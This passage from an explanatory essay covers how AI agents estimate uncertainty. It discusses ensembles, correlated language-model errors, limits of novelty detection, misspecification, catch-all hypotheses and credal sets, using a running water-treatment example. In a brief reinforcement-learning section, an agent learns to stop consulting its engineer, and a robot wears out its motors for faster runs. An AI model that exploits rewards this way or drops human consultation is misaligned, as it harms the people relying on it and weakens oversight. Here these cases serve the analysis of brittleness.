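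They also tested how well mutual information estimates the long-run fall in entropy. They used very simple models that were certain to find the truth eventually, trained them on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, and repeated each test 50 times. The estimate could be far off with little data but improved with more. Total entropy estimated the long-run fall better in the setups they studied, but choosing new training examples by mutual information still produced better models than choosing them by total entropy. They suggest this is because mutual information approximates what the next observation will reveal about the parameters. This supports using the epistemic part to decide which training examples to collect next, but gives much less support to using it to decide whether to trust a prediction.

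### Model error that passes for noise

A model can also count its own mistakes as chance. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, explains how this happens in networks that predict both a number and the noise around it. During training, the network learns the noise level from the gaps between its predictions and the data. Those gaps contain both real noise and any systematic error in the predictions, and the network cannot separate the two. If a quantity has no noise but the predictions are always off by 2, the learned variance will be about 4, and all of it will count as aleatoric.

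They demonstrated this with an artificial curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise (a variance of 0.0016 at $x$ = 0.2), and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy (0.66 at $x$ = 0.9). A good method should find mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right. They trained an ensemble of 10 networks with the usual constraints that keep networks from fitting noise, but these made the networks smooth over the wiggles in much the same way. On the left, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was too high and the epistemic uncertainty stayed low, even though the predictions there were plainly wrong.

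The members of an ordinary ensemble start from different random points but train on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would have changed with a different sample. In their second experiment, Jiménez and colleagues measured both effects by drawing 20 fresh datasets from the same source and training 10 networks on each. The ordinary ensemble's epistemic estimate reflected only the variation from random starts and was lower than the total variation across the 200 networks. Every other method they tested also gave estimates below that total, including ensembles that resample the training data for each member.

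A one-dimensional curve cannot show how large these errors are in a modern language model. The argument about shared training data applies more widely, because it follows from how designers build such ensembles. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking separately for systematic error, using data kept out of training or expert help, and treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

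Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that systematic error should not count as uncertainty. They derive aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a loss function, along with a third term, bias, for the gap between the average prediction and reality. If the true rate is 50% for the ensemble whose members all give 0.99, their method with logarithmic loss gives 0.08 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, no epistemic uncertainty, and 0.92 bits of bias. Jiménez and colleagues would count the 0.92 bits as epistemic uncertainty and call the estimate of zero incomplete. Alamri and colleagues regard zero as the correct answer to a narrower question about the model's own beliefs.

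Their reply clarifies the terms but doesn't help the agent much, because computing the bias requires the true rate, which both sides accept is unavailable to the model. Under either set of definitions, the agent still gets 0.08 and 0 from its ensemble, and it will act on them unless somebody has checked the model against outside data.

### Limits of small ensembles

Even without bias, an ensemble of limited size cannot produce some combinations of the two parts. If five members are each completely certain about a yes/no question, the aleatoric part is zero and the members can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The epistemic part must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits, with no possible values in between. Christensen and colleagues map these gaps and find that they lie where the aleatoric part is at most $\log(2)/N$, or $1/N$ bits, for an ensemble of $N$ members. They prove the exact boundary for questions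 with two possible answers, but for questions with more answers it remains a conjecture, which their simulations support.

The gaps limit how much of the uncertainty in a confident prediction can count as epistemic. Suppose an ensemble gives an average of 2% for the valve fault. With up to 50 members, the epistemic part is largest when all but one give exactly zero. With two members, that means 0 and 4%, which makes only 0.02 of the 0.14 bits epistemic. With ten members, nine at zero and one at 20%, the epistemic part is 0.07 bits, just under half. The full 0.14 bits can be epistemic only once there are 50 members, with one at 100% and the other 49 at zero. An agent instructed to gather data whenever the epistemic part is the larger one would therefore never do so at 2% with an ensemble of two, five or ten, however little its designers knew about the valves.

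Christensen and colleagues also looked for this effect in image-recognition networks with between 4 and 41 million parameters. The larger networks were more confident, and the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share. The researchers also hid three categories of images during training to test whether the epistemic or the aleatoric part was better at flagging those images as unfamiliar. The epistemic part should be better at this, but the aleatoric part often was. Christensen and colleagues don't think the gaps are the only reason the epistemic share fell. Other researchers have suggested that a large network already averages over many smaller ones internally, which would make the ensemble's members disagree less.

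### The case for keeping the split

Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. Alamri and colleagues summarize their view as being that the problems come from the limits of current mathematical frameworks, so a bad formula for ignorance is no reason to give up the concept. Sale and colleagues also accept that what counts as epistemic depends on the modeling assumptions.

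Alamri and colleagues illustrate that dependence with two ways of using the same ensemble. Suppose one member gives 0 and the other gives 1. If the operators plan to install just one of them, the disagreement leaves them uncertain which to choose, and the full bit is epistemic. If they plan to use the average, they have a single model that gives 50%, and the same bit is part of that model's entropy and counts as aleatoric. Similarly, rent is a fixed cost this month and a variable cost over ten years, but the distinction is still useful to accountants who specify the period. Designers can likewise keep the split as long as they specify the model and the data that might be collected.

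This defense also answers a well-known objection to mutual information. Critics argue that a model that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible is completely ignorant, so its epistemic uncertainty should be at the maximum. The formula gives it only 0.28 bits, as with the coin, but gives a full bit to two members at 0 and 1. Alamri and colleagues answer that mutual information measures how far the members lie from their average, and members at the extremes lie farthest away. This describes the formula accurately, but a designer who wants to measure complete ignorance still needs a different formula.

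The best practical evidence for the split comes from systems that estimate the two parts from separate sources. Mukherjee and colleagues attach five small prediction modules to a language model and use the disagreement among them to estimate the epistemic part. They estimate the aleatoric part with another module, trained to predict how much human annotators will disagree about a text. In tests on restaurant reviews, one version's aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators chose "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship). Its epistemic score had a correlation of 0.25 with the program's errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. The same version also beat the ensemble on both measures in tests on emotional and hateful language, but by smaller margins.

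The two parts clearly tracked different things in these tests. The researchers trained the aleatoric module on annotator disagreement, so its high figure is less surprising than it looks, but it does show that a program can learn to recognize ambiguous text. The link between the epistemic part and errors was weak, at only 0.09 on the emotion test. The version that scored 0.74 also classified 68.2% of reviews correctly, against 71.1% for the ordinary ensemble. The method needs cases that several people have judged differently, so it suits matters of opinion, such as how good a waiter was, better than matters of fact, such as whether a valve is faulty.

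Results for language models that answer questions are more mixed. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) avoid the computation an ensemble requires by calculating how strongly small changes to a model's parameters would alter the probability of its answer. They use this sensitivity as the epistemic part and compute the aleatoric part from the probability itself. They measured how often the combined score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one (guessing would do so half the time). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, it did so about 63% of the time, the best average result among the methods they compared. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, it did little better than guessing. They suggest that this kind of score is most informative when a model's probability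 is split between plausible answers, and least informative when the answer depends on whether the model has memorized a fact.

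## Why an estimate can stay low in a situation the model leaves out

The agent at the water-treatment works flushed the lines because its estimate stayed at 2% with a contaminant in the pipes. The general argument behind the example has four premises:

1. A program computes every uncertainty score from the hypotheses, labels or features that its model contains.
2. A situation can differ from familiar ones in a way that none of these register.
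3. The score can then be low even though acting is dangerous.
4. A rule that looks only at the score will act.

The premises about how programs compute scores and how the rule uses them are true almost by definition. Most of the dispute is about how often a dangerous situation goes unnoticed.

### Why models leave things out

Entropy and ensemble disagreement depend on a list of possible answers. A novelty detector depends on features, the quantities a network has learned to extract from its input. Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives, also need someone to define the space of hypotheses first, as Lehman and colleagues point out.

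Designers cannot solve this problem by modeling everything. In the lecture *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) gives two long-standing reasons. Nobody can list all the preconditions for an action to work (the qualification problem), and nobody can list all its consequences (the ramification problem). For example, flushing clears deposits only if the pumps run, the drains are open, nobody has emptied a tanker into the wrong tank, and so on. Dietterich adds a statistical reason to leave things out. A trained model's error rate tends to rise with its complexity and fall with the number of examples, so designers who have few examples should deliberately keep the model simple.

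Leaving out information that the main task doesn't need can make new things harder to detect. Dietterich describes a program trained to sort photographs of freshwater insects into 29 classes. The researchers first used black-and-white images because tests showed that these were enough to tell the classes apart. But color was very useful for spotting insects that belonged to none of the classes. Similarly, the operators of a works might ignore a sensor that never helped distinguish deposits from valve faults, even though it was the only one that reacted to the contaminant.

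Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz think that some of this blindness is unavoidable, because a system that had to consider every possible pattern could never decide anything. They mention an experiment in which kittens raised among vertical stripes later failed to react to horizontal ones.

### Ensembles with shared blind spots

A second model may not notice what the first one missed, because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

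In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one.

Some of this agreement may come from a preference for certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced the largest part of the shared pattern in its data to this preference, and little remained once the researchers rotated the options. The multiple-choice figures may therefore overstate how much the models' gaps in knowledge overlap.

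Answer letters cannot explain the results for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unknown quantities. If the biases of 15 models were independent, averaging their estimates would shrink the bias by a factor of about 3.9. On two of the four data sets, the actual factors were 1.00 and 1.04, which is almost no improvement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

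These studies show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears, although they used questions with known answers and so do not directly measure what happens when every model leaves something out. If five networks at the works were trained on the same alarm records, and none of those records included a contaminant, all five would probably give about 2%, so the epistemic part of their uncertainty would be close to zero.

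### Growing confident in the wrong cause

More evidence normally reduces the risk of a mistake, but it can increase that risk if the true cause is not among the hypotheses, a condition statisticians call misspecification.

Suppose a sensor at the works gives a cloudy reading 60% of the time with ordinary deposits, 20% of the time with a valve fault, and 50% of the time with the contaminant. The agent knows only the first two figures. It takes 20 independent readings while the contaminant is in the pipes, and 10 of them are cloudy. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the odds of deposits against a valve fault become

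$$\frac{0.98}{0.02}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^{10}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{10} \approx 2800$$

The agent's odds against a valve fault have risen from 49:1 to about 2,800:1. Its estimate of a valve fault has therefore fallen from 2% to 0.035%, and its calculated expected loss from flushing from 2.0 to 0.035. The arithmetic is correct, but the actual loss from flushing is still 1000. The calculation only compares the listed causes with each other, so with more readings, nearly all the probability would go to whichever listed cause predicts them least badly.

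Separately checking how well the favored cause fits the readings can sometimes reveal the problem. In 200 readings, deposits should give about 120 cloudy ones and the contaminant about 100. If deposits were the cause, a count as low as 100 would occur in fewer than one in 200 sets of 200 readings, so the agent would have good reason to doubt its list of causes. But the check needs many readings, and it could not detect the contaminant if the contaminant also gave cloudy readings 60% of the time.

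An agent can remain just as confident after the world changes. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, imagine a chess program that faces a sudden change in how the rook moves. With enough practice beforehand, its epistemic uncertainty about the effects of its moves should have dropped to zero. That confidence is based on rules that no longer apply, and the program could not have foreseen the change however much it practiced under them.

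### Different situations with the same features

Networks often discard the information that would show an input is unlike their training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the two had very similar features. Li and colleagues applied a common detector that measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Given a picture of a dog and a picture of an airplane, cat or truck, the detector ranked the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network's confidence would not be a reliable backup, because the network calculates it from the same features.

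They also studied larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave a simple classifier examples of the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel examples in advance. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two on the harder sets. Another test used only the features that best revealed a particular kind of novelty. This improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of novelty made detection worse for others. A designer would therefore need to know which kind of novelty to expect before choosing the features.

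### When a program can learn to detect novelty

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They call a detection problem learnable if a single algorithm's average error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation the problem allows, as the number of examples grows. They proved that no such algorithm exists if the problem places no restrictions on the situations.

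One obstacle is that familiar and novel causes can produce the same input. Suppose 10% of deposit alarms and 50% of contaminant alarms show the same pattern, and every other pattern reveals its cause. The detector must either accept the shared pattern as familiar or reject it. If contaminants cause a share $\alpha$ of all alarms, accepting the pattern is wrong for $0.5\alpha$ of alarms, and rejecting it is wrong for $0.1(1-\alpha)$. If all errors count equally, rejecting is better when $\alpha$ is more than one in six. But records without any contaminants look the same whatever $\alpha$ is, so an algorithm trained on them will return the same detector in every case, and that detector will make the worse choice for some values of $\alpha$.

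Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps that either kind of input could fill. For standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any digital sensor has a finite number of possible inputs, but the number is usually so huge that the result gives little assurance for a realistic amount of data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors that only have to rank inputs by unfamiliarity, without a cutoff.

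They also proved that detection is learnable in some favorable cases. In one such case, novel inputs are always at least a certain distance from familiar ones, as with images that differ in both subject and style. They concluded that, in practice, nobody should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They use a looser definition of learnability that lets some situations require more examples than others. Lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, unless the probabilities of either also change smoothly from one input to the next. They suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties like this. These results do not cover a contaminant with the same readings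 as ordinary deposits, because that is a case of overlap.

### Reinforcement learning and brittleness

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions move a fixed environment from one state to another and produce rewards. Lehman and colleagues argue that this framework rules out unknown unknowns because it normally assumes that the agent will be used in the same environment it trained in.

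Most methods also treat each practice run as independent of the others. A robot can therefore learn to finish slightly faster by wearing out its motors, because the next run does not include the damage. Later rewards also count for less than immediate ones. The agent maximizes

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a loss of 1000 that occurs 500 steps later counts as only 6.6. An agent at the works would prefer that to an immediate loss of 10 from refusing, even if it knew all about the contaminant.

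Some methods train agents in many different environments or expose them to disturbances. Lehman and colleagues reply that a person still has to specify the range of environments and disturbances, so the training leaves out anything that person fails to anticipate.

They also argue that optimizing within the framework can make agents more brittle. An airplane that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination may do slightly better in normal conditions, but extra fuel gives the crew more options when something unexpected happens. The extra fuel will look wasteful to an agent that never encounters unexpected events in training.

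The same would happen at the works. In a simulator where deposits cause 98% of alarms and valve faults cause 2%, flushing every time has a lower average loss than always asking the engineer (2.0 against 3.2), so training would teach the agent to stop asking. Its average loss in the simulator would fall by 1.2 per alarm, but its loss from a real contaminant would rise from 13 to 1000. If many plants used copies of the same agent, they could all make this mistake.

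Lehman and colleagues rely on examples such as the 2007 mortgage crisis, which they blame partly on models that assumed risky loans would not default together. They do not measure how much robustness an agent loses through training, and that loss depends on what the training contains. If the simulator included some alarms that only an engineer could explain, the agent would be rewarded for asking about them and might learn to ask about other strange readings too.

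### Broader training data

One objection is that, although situations can differ in ways a model does not register, such cases are becoming rare because large models train on such broad data. The model used by the agent at the works includes two causes of trouble, whereas a language model trained on text about Lowermoor might suggest contamination even if no engineer had listed it.

Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad data and the ability of large networks to generalize cover a wide range of behavior, and that this may be enough for many ordinary situations. They also say that the failures of current models keep changing. For example, they say language models failed "until recently" at ARC, a set of puzzles designed to have little support in training data. They still expect surprises, because people keep inventing new products and new ways to use and attack models.

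The reply is convincing about how often the problem occurs, but it doesn't rule it out. General knowledge helps only if it reaches the part of the system that computes the score. If a language model knows about aluminum sulfate but takes its 2% from a separate program with two labels, the score will be just as low as before.

### Detectors that catch many novel cases

Another reply is that the score need not stay low, because detectors often give novel inputs a high score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested four detectors on networks trained on ImageNet, with cutoffs set to reject 5% of a sample of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of novel images each detector wrongly accepted.

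| Novel images | MaxLogit | ASH | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NINCO (similar to familiar images) | 77.2 | 67.6 | 30.8 | 73.3 |
| SSB-Hard (similar) | 84.8 | 83.2 | 47.2 | 87.1 |
| iNaturalist (clearly different) | 51.8 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 58.5 |
| Texture (clearly different) | 52.9 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenImage-O (clearly different) | 58.6 | 34.6 | 21.5 | 55.3 |

MaxLogit uses the network's strongest output, and ASH does the same after simplifying the network's internal signals. Mahalanobis and KNN measure the distance to familiar images. KNN had the best result in the table on textures and the worst on SSB-Hard, which fits the conclusion that no detector works everywhere. Mahalanobis did by far the best on novel images that resemble familiar ones, but its error rate on new images of familiar kinds was 34.1%, compared with 25% to 27% for the others. The detectors catch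 many novel images but are weakest on those that resemble familiar ones, which a person would also find easiest to overlook.

### Panels of different models

A panel of independently trained models might also produce a warning when a single model's score stays low. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from four different developers solve the same problems separately and chose the answer that most of them gave. The panel answered 56.7% of 30 competition mathematics problems correctly, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among repeated answers from one model. On graduate science questions, the gain was 2.6 percentage points, too small to rule out chance.

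Liu also derived a formula for the share of questions on which all $M$ models give the same wrong answer, so that their agreement conceals the error:

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. Take four models that are each right 90% of the time, with $s$ = 0.9. If their errors are independent, all four give the same wrong answer on fewer than 1 question in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.5, this happens on about 1 in 50.

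The measured floor was zero on the competition problems, 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on a broad test of knowledge, where the multiple-choice format made wrong answers more likely to match. A mixed panel therefore improves on repeated answers from one model, especially in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ. It helps less when all the models have learned the same misconception.

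### Rules that use more than the score

Designers can also accept the first three premises and change the rule. Dietterich suggests comparing how often a program reports each category with how often that category should occur. If the works normally had two deposit alarms a month and then had ten in one day, an agent could call the engineer even though each alarm alone scored 2%. He also suggests checking whether an agent's estimate of its prospects improves as it nears its goal, because a fall may mean the world has changed.

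Checks like these can catch a problem that no single score reveals, but often only after the agent has acted a few times. They also don't determine what the agent should do next. Lehman and colleagues say the same of novelty detection in general, since a graceful response depends heavily on the context.

### What a high score is still worth

By this argument, a low score does not prove that a situation is safe. The argument does not establish how often situations with low scores are dangerous, and it gives no reason to ignore a high score. A high score may have a harmless explanation, since familiar but ambiguous inputs also make networks uncertain, as Li and colleagues note, but it can still be a good reason to ask.

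Suppose the works installs a detector that flags 70% of contaminant alarms but also 15% of familiar ones, and the agent asks the engineer about every flagged alarm. Each false warning adds 1.2 to the expected loss, or an average of 0.18 per familiar alarm. When a contaminant is in the pipes, the average loss falls from 1000 to about 309. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the 30% of contaminant alarms that the detector misses, where the agent still sees a low score and flushes the lines.

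## Giving a probability to what is not on the list

The simplest repair for the agent at the water-treatment works is to add an entry for whatever its model leaves out. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all hypothesis. Friedman's reply to Knight can be extended to it, because "something not on the list" is itself a conceivable event. A follower of the statistician Leonard Savage can treat it like any other state. Savage showed in 1954 that people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions choose as if they gave every state a probability and minimized expected loss. Those conditions concern preferences, so they can cover a vague state as well as a precise one if the agent can rank its options in it.

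### The break-even probability

Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a probability $q$, shrinks its other two probabilities in proportion, and assigns the catch-all the same losses as the contaminant. The expected loss is then $2(1-q) + 1000q$ for flushing and $3.2(1-q) + 13q$ for asking.

| Option | Expected loss | $q$ = 0 | $q$ = 0.1% | $q$ = 0.2% | $q$ = 1% | $q$ = 10% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
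| Act | $2 + 998q$ | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 101.8 |
| Ask | $3.2 + 9.8q$ | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Hedge | $4.52 + 95.48q$ | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| Refuse | $10$ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Asking becomes the best choice once $q$ passes about 0.12%, or one alarm in 820. If no engineer is on call, the agent should switch from flushing to hedging at 0.28% and from hedging to refusing at 5.7%.

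The break-even point depends heavily on how bad the unlisted state would be. If flushing has a loss of $L$ there, asking is better when

$$q > \frac{1.2}{L - 11.8}$$

If the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 0.0012%, or one alarm in 83,000. The reply therefore works formally, but it makes the decision depend on a probability and a loss for something nobody has described.

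### Where the two numbers could come from

This dependence matters less than it seems to, because the agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. If an operator thinks that one alarm in fifty has an unlisted cause and a colleague thinks it is one in two hundred, both estimates are on the same side of that point, so both people will tell the agent to ask.

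Records can also help with the catch-all's probability. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about decisions with an incomplete list of possibilities, mention economists who base this probability on how often the agent has overlooked things before. This method doesn't require anyone to describe the next surprise. If 3 of the last 1,000 alarms at the works had causes that were not on the list at the time, a reasonable estimate is 0.3%, and the agent should ask.

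A record without surprises is weak evidence that they are rare unless it is very long. To reject a surprise rate of 0.12% at the usual 95% confidence level, an operator would need about 2,500 alarms in a row without a surprise, assuming that surprises occur independently. Rejecting the break-even probability of 0.0012% would take about 250,000. Few plants could collect that many alarms before someone changed the equipment.

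The loss is harder to estimate, and it is uncertain even whether flushing or asking would lead to the larger loss. The calculation assumes that an unlisted cause makes flushing dangerous and waiting safe, but flushing could just as well remove the cause and delay make it worse, as with bacteria that multiply in standing water. Suppose that for half of all unlisted causes the loss is 1000 if the agent flushes and 13 if it asks, and that for the other half these losses are reversed. The catch-all then adds the same amount to the expected loss of both options, and flushing remains better than asking for any $q$ below 1. A catch-all favors caution only if there is some reason to think that unlisted causes usually make acting worse than waiting.

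Steele and Stefánsson think experience can provide such a reason. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome on the list and still decide against it, because the unlisted outcomes, represented by a last column marked "??", make the plan too risky overall. The policymaker could defend this decision on the grounds that the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful disruptions.

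They also show that an observer can work backward from this choice. If the policymaker follows expected utility and refuses the plan, they must judge the unlisted outcomes to be much worse with the plan than without it. This helps to interpret the choice of a person who already has a view about the risk, but it is less useful to the designers of an AI agent, who have to supply the numbers before the agent can choose.

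One of their principles, *Awareness Reflection*, does constrain the probability. When an agent expects to learn of new possibilities and expects nothing else about it to change, its current probabilities should equal the average of the ones it expects to have afterward. Suppose the agent thinks a talk with an engineer has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving it with a 2% probability for some cause it has not considered, and a 9 in 10 chance of leaving it with none. Its probability for the catch-all should already be 0.2%, which is enough to make asking the better choice. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent that violates the principle would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

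The Bayesian reply therefore still works as a way to organize the decision, and it can settle the decision if someone has recorded how often past surprises happened and how much harm they did. Without such records, it mostly restates the problem as a question about how often surprises happen and whom they hurt.

### Whether a catch-all makes sense

Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic worry about the catch-all. To understand "everything else that might happen", an agent would seem to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks. They therefore reject a catch-all that covers everything the agent has missed, but accept one that stands for whatever the agent suspects it has left out. They compare this to the thought that "some unusual road incident" might delay a trip to work. Only an agent that suspects its list is incomplete can use this version, and the agent at the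 works has no such suspicion unless its designers build one in.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all and argues that the case against it fails. In this view, ordinary Bayesian methods already handle new possibilities well. The dispute matters for a theory of ideal reasoning but has little effect on the works, since both sides allow an agent that suspects a gap to put a probability on it.

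### Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

Suppose the engineer now tells the agent about contaminants. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot incorporate this new possibility, because it only moves probability among states already in the model. Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that Bayesian updating shrinks the set of possibilities as evidence rules some out, whereas discoveries expand it.

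They build the states from the actions a person thinks are available and the consequences that person thinks could follow. Each state specifies one consequence for every action, so two actions and two consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states, and adding a third consequence gives 3 × 3 = 9. The list can also change when someone discovers a new action, as physicists did when they learned how to start a nuclear chain reaction, or when someone discovers a new link between a known action and a known consequence. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that the water bred the mosquitoes that spread it.

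From a set of conditions on preferences, Karni and Vierø derive a rule for making room for new states. Probability moves to them from the old states in proportion, so the ratios among the old states stay the same:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

At the works, the odds of deposits against a valve fault are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. If the agent gives contaminants a probability of 5% after hearing from the engineer, deposits fall to 93.1% and the valve fault to 1.9%, which leaves those odds unchanged. The expected loss of flushing rises to 51.9, while that of asking is 3.7. The break-even calculation used the same rule when it shrank the two known causes in proportion. An agent can use the rule to adjust its old probabilities, but not to choose the 5% for the new possibility.

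Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule does not always hold, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This suggestion should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though both were already on your list.

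They also discuss a case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion 50% each. You then realize that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Stonehenge should take probability only from the lion, since the chance of heads is still 50%. The works could easily face the same problem. If contaminants produced the readings that the agent had learned to associate with valve faults, the probability of contaminants should come mainly from the 2% for valve faults, and hardly at all from the 98% for deposits.

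Defenders might reply that these cases combine two events, a discovery that leaves the ratios unchanged and a separate lesson that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that could prompt the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead has the agent first revise its picture of what is possible and then extend its probabilities to the new picture. A rule like reverse Bayesianism can apply only to the second stage. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that no plausible restriction will make reverse Bayesianism give the right results.

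Steele and Stefánsson keep a limited version, in which the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same if the discovery favors neither. They admit that this is true almost by definition. It is still a useful check, because a designer can ask whether a new cause resembles one of the old ones before letting the agent reduce all the old probabilities by the same proportion.

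### Ranking options with a set of probabilities

Another fix is to replace the single probability with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The agent treats every distribution in the set as compatible with its evidence.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known motive in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When the prizes are equal, most people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for each color fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow is included in both options.

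A credal set can explain the pattern. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who compares bets by their lowest chance of winning will prefer red to black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). Strict Bayesians regard this pattern as a mistake, while its defenders see it as a sensible response to the difference between known and unknown proportions.

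An AI system can choose with a credal set in several ways. It can compute each option's expected loss under every distribution in the set and pick the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. It can also use a rule called maximality, which removes an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution.

Suppose the records at the works are so thin that the chance of a valve fault could be anywhere from 0 to 4%. Expected loss changes linearly with that chance, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. The last column adds a catch-all with a probability of up to 1%.

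| Option | Expected loss, no fault | Expected loss, 4% fault | Highest, with catch-all up to 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act | 0.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Ask | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hedge | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Refuse | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the agent considers only the two known causes, the highest expected loss is 4.0 for flushing and 3.4 for asking, so it asks. With a single estimate of 2%, in the middle of the same range, it would have flushed. The credal set therefore changes the decision, which splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic could not do under expected loss.

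Maximality removes hedging and refusing, because asking is better than both under every distribution. It keeps flushing and asking, since flushing is better if the valves never fail and asking is better if they fail 4% of the time. The agent then needs another rule to choose between the two. This indecision can be useful to a designer, because it identifies the cases where the evidence does not settle the choice. The designer could easily write a standing instruction to consult someone in those cases.

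With a credal set, the designers no longer need a best estimate of the catch-all's probability, $q$, but they still need an upper limit on it. If the chance of a valve fault is exactly 2%, an agent using the worst-case calculation switches to asking when the upper limit on $q$ passes 0.12%. The designers cannot simply make the set as wide as possible, because if it contains every distribution over the three states, the agent compares only the worst losses in the table and refuses at every alarm.

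### Elga's objection

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent would never use a credal set, because no acceptable rule connects the set to its choices. Take any claim $H$, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You know that you will receive two offers, one right after the other, and that you will learn nothing about $H$ in between:

- Bet A loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 if it is false.
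- Bet B wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if it is false.

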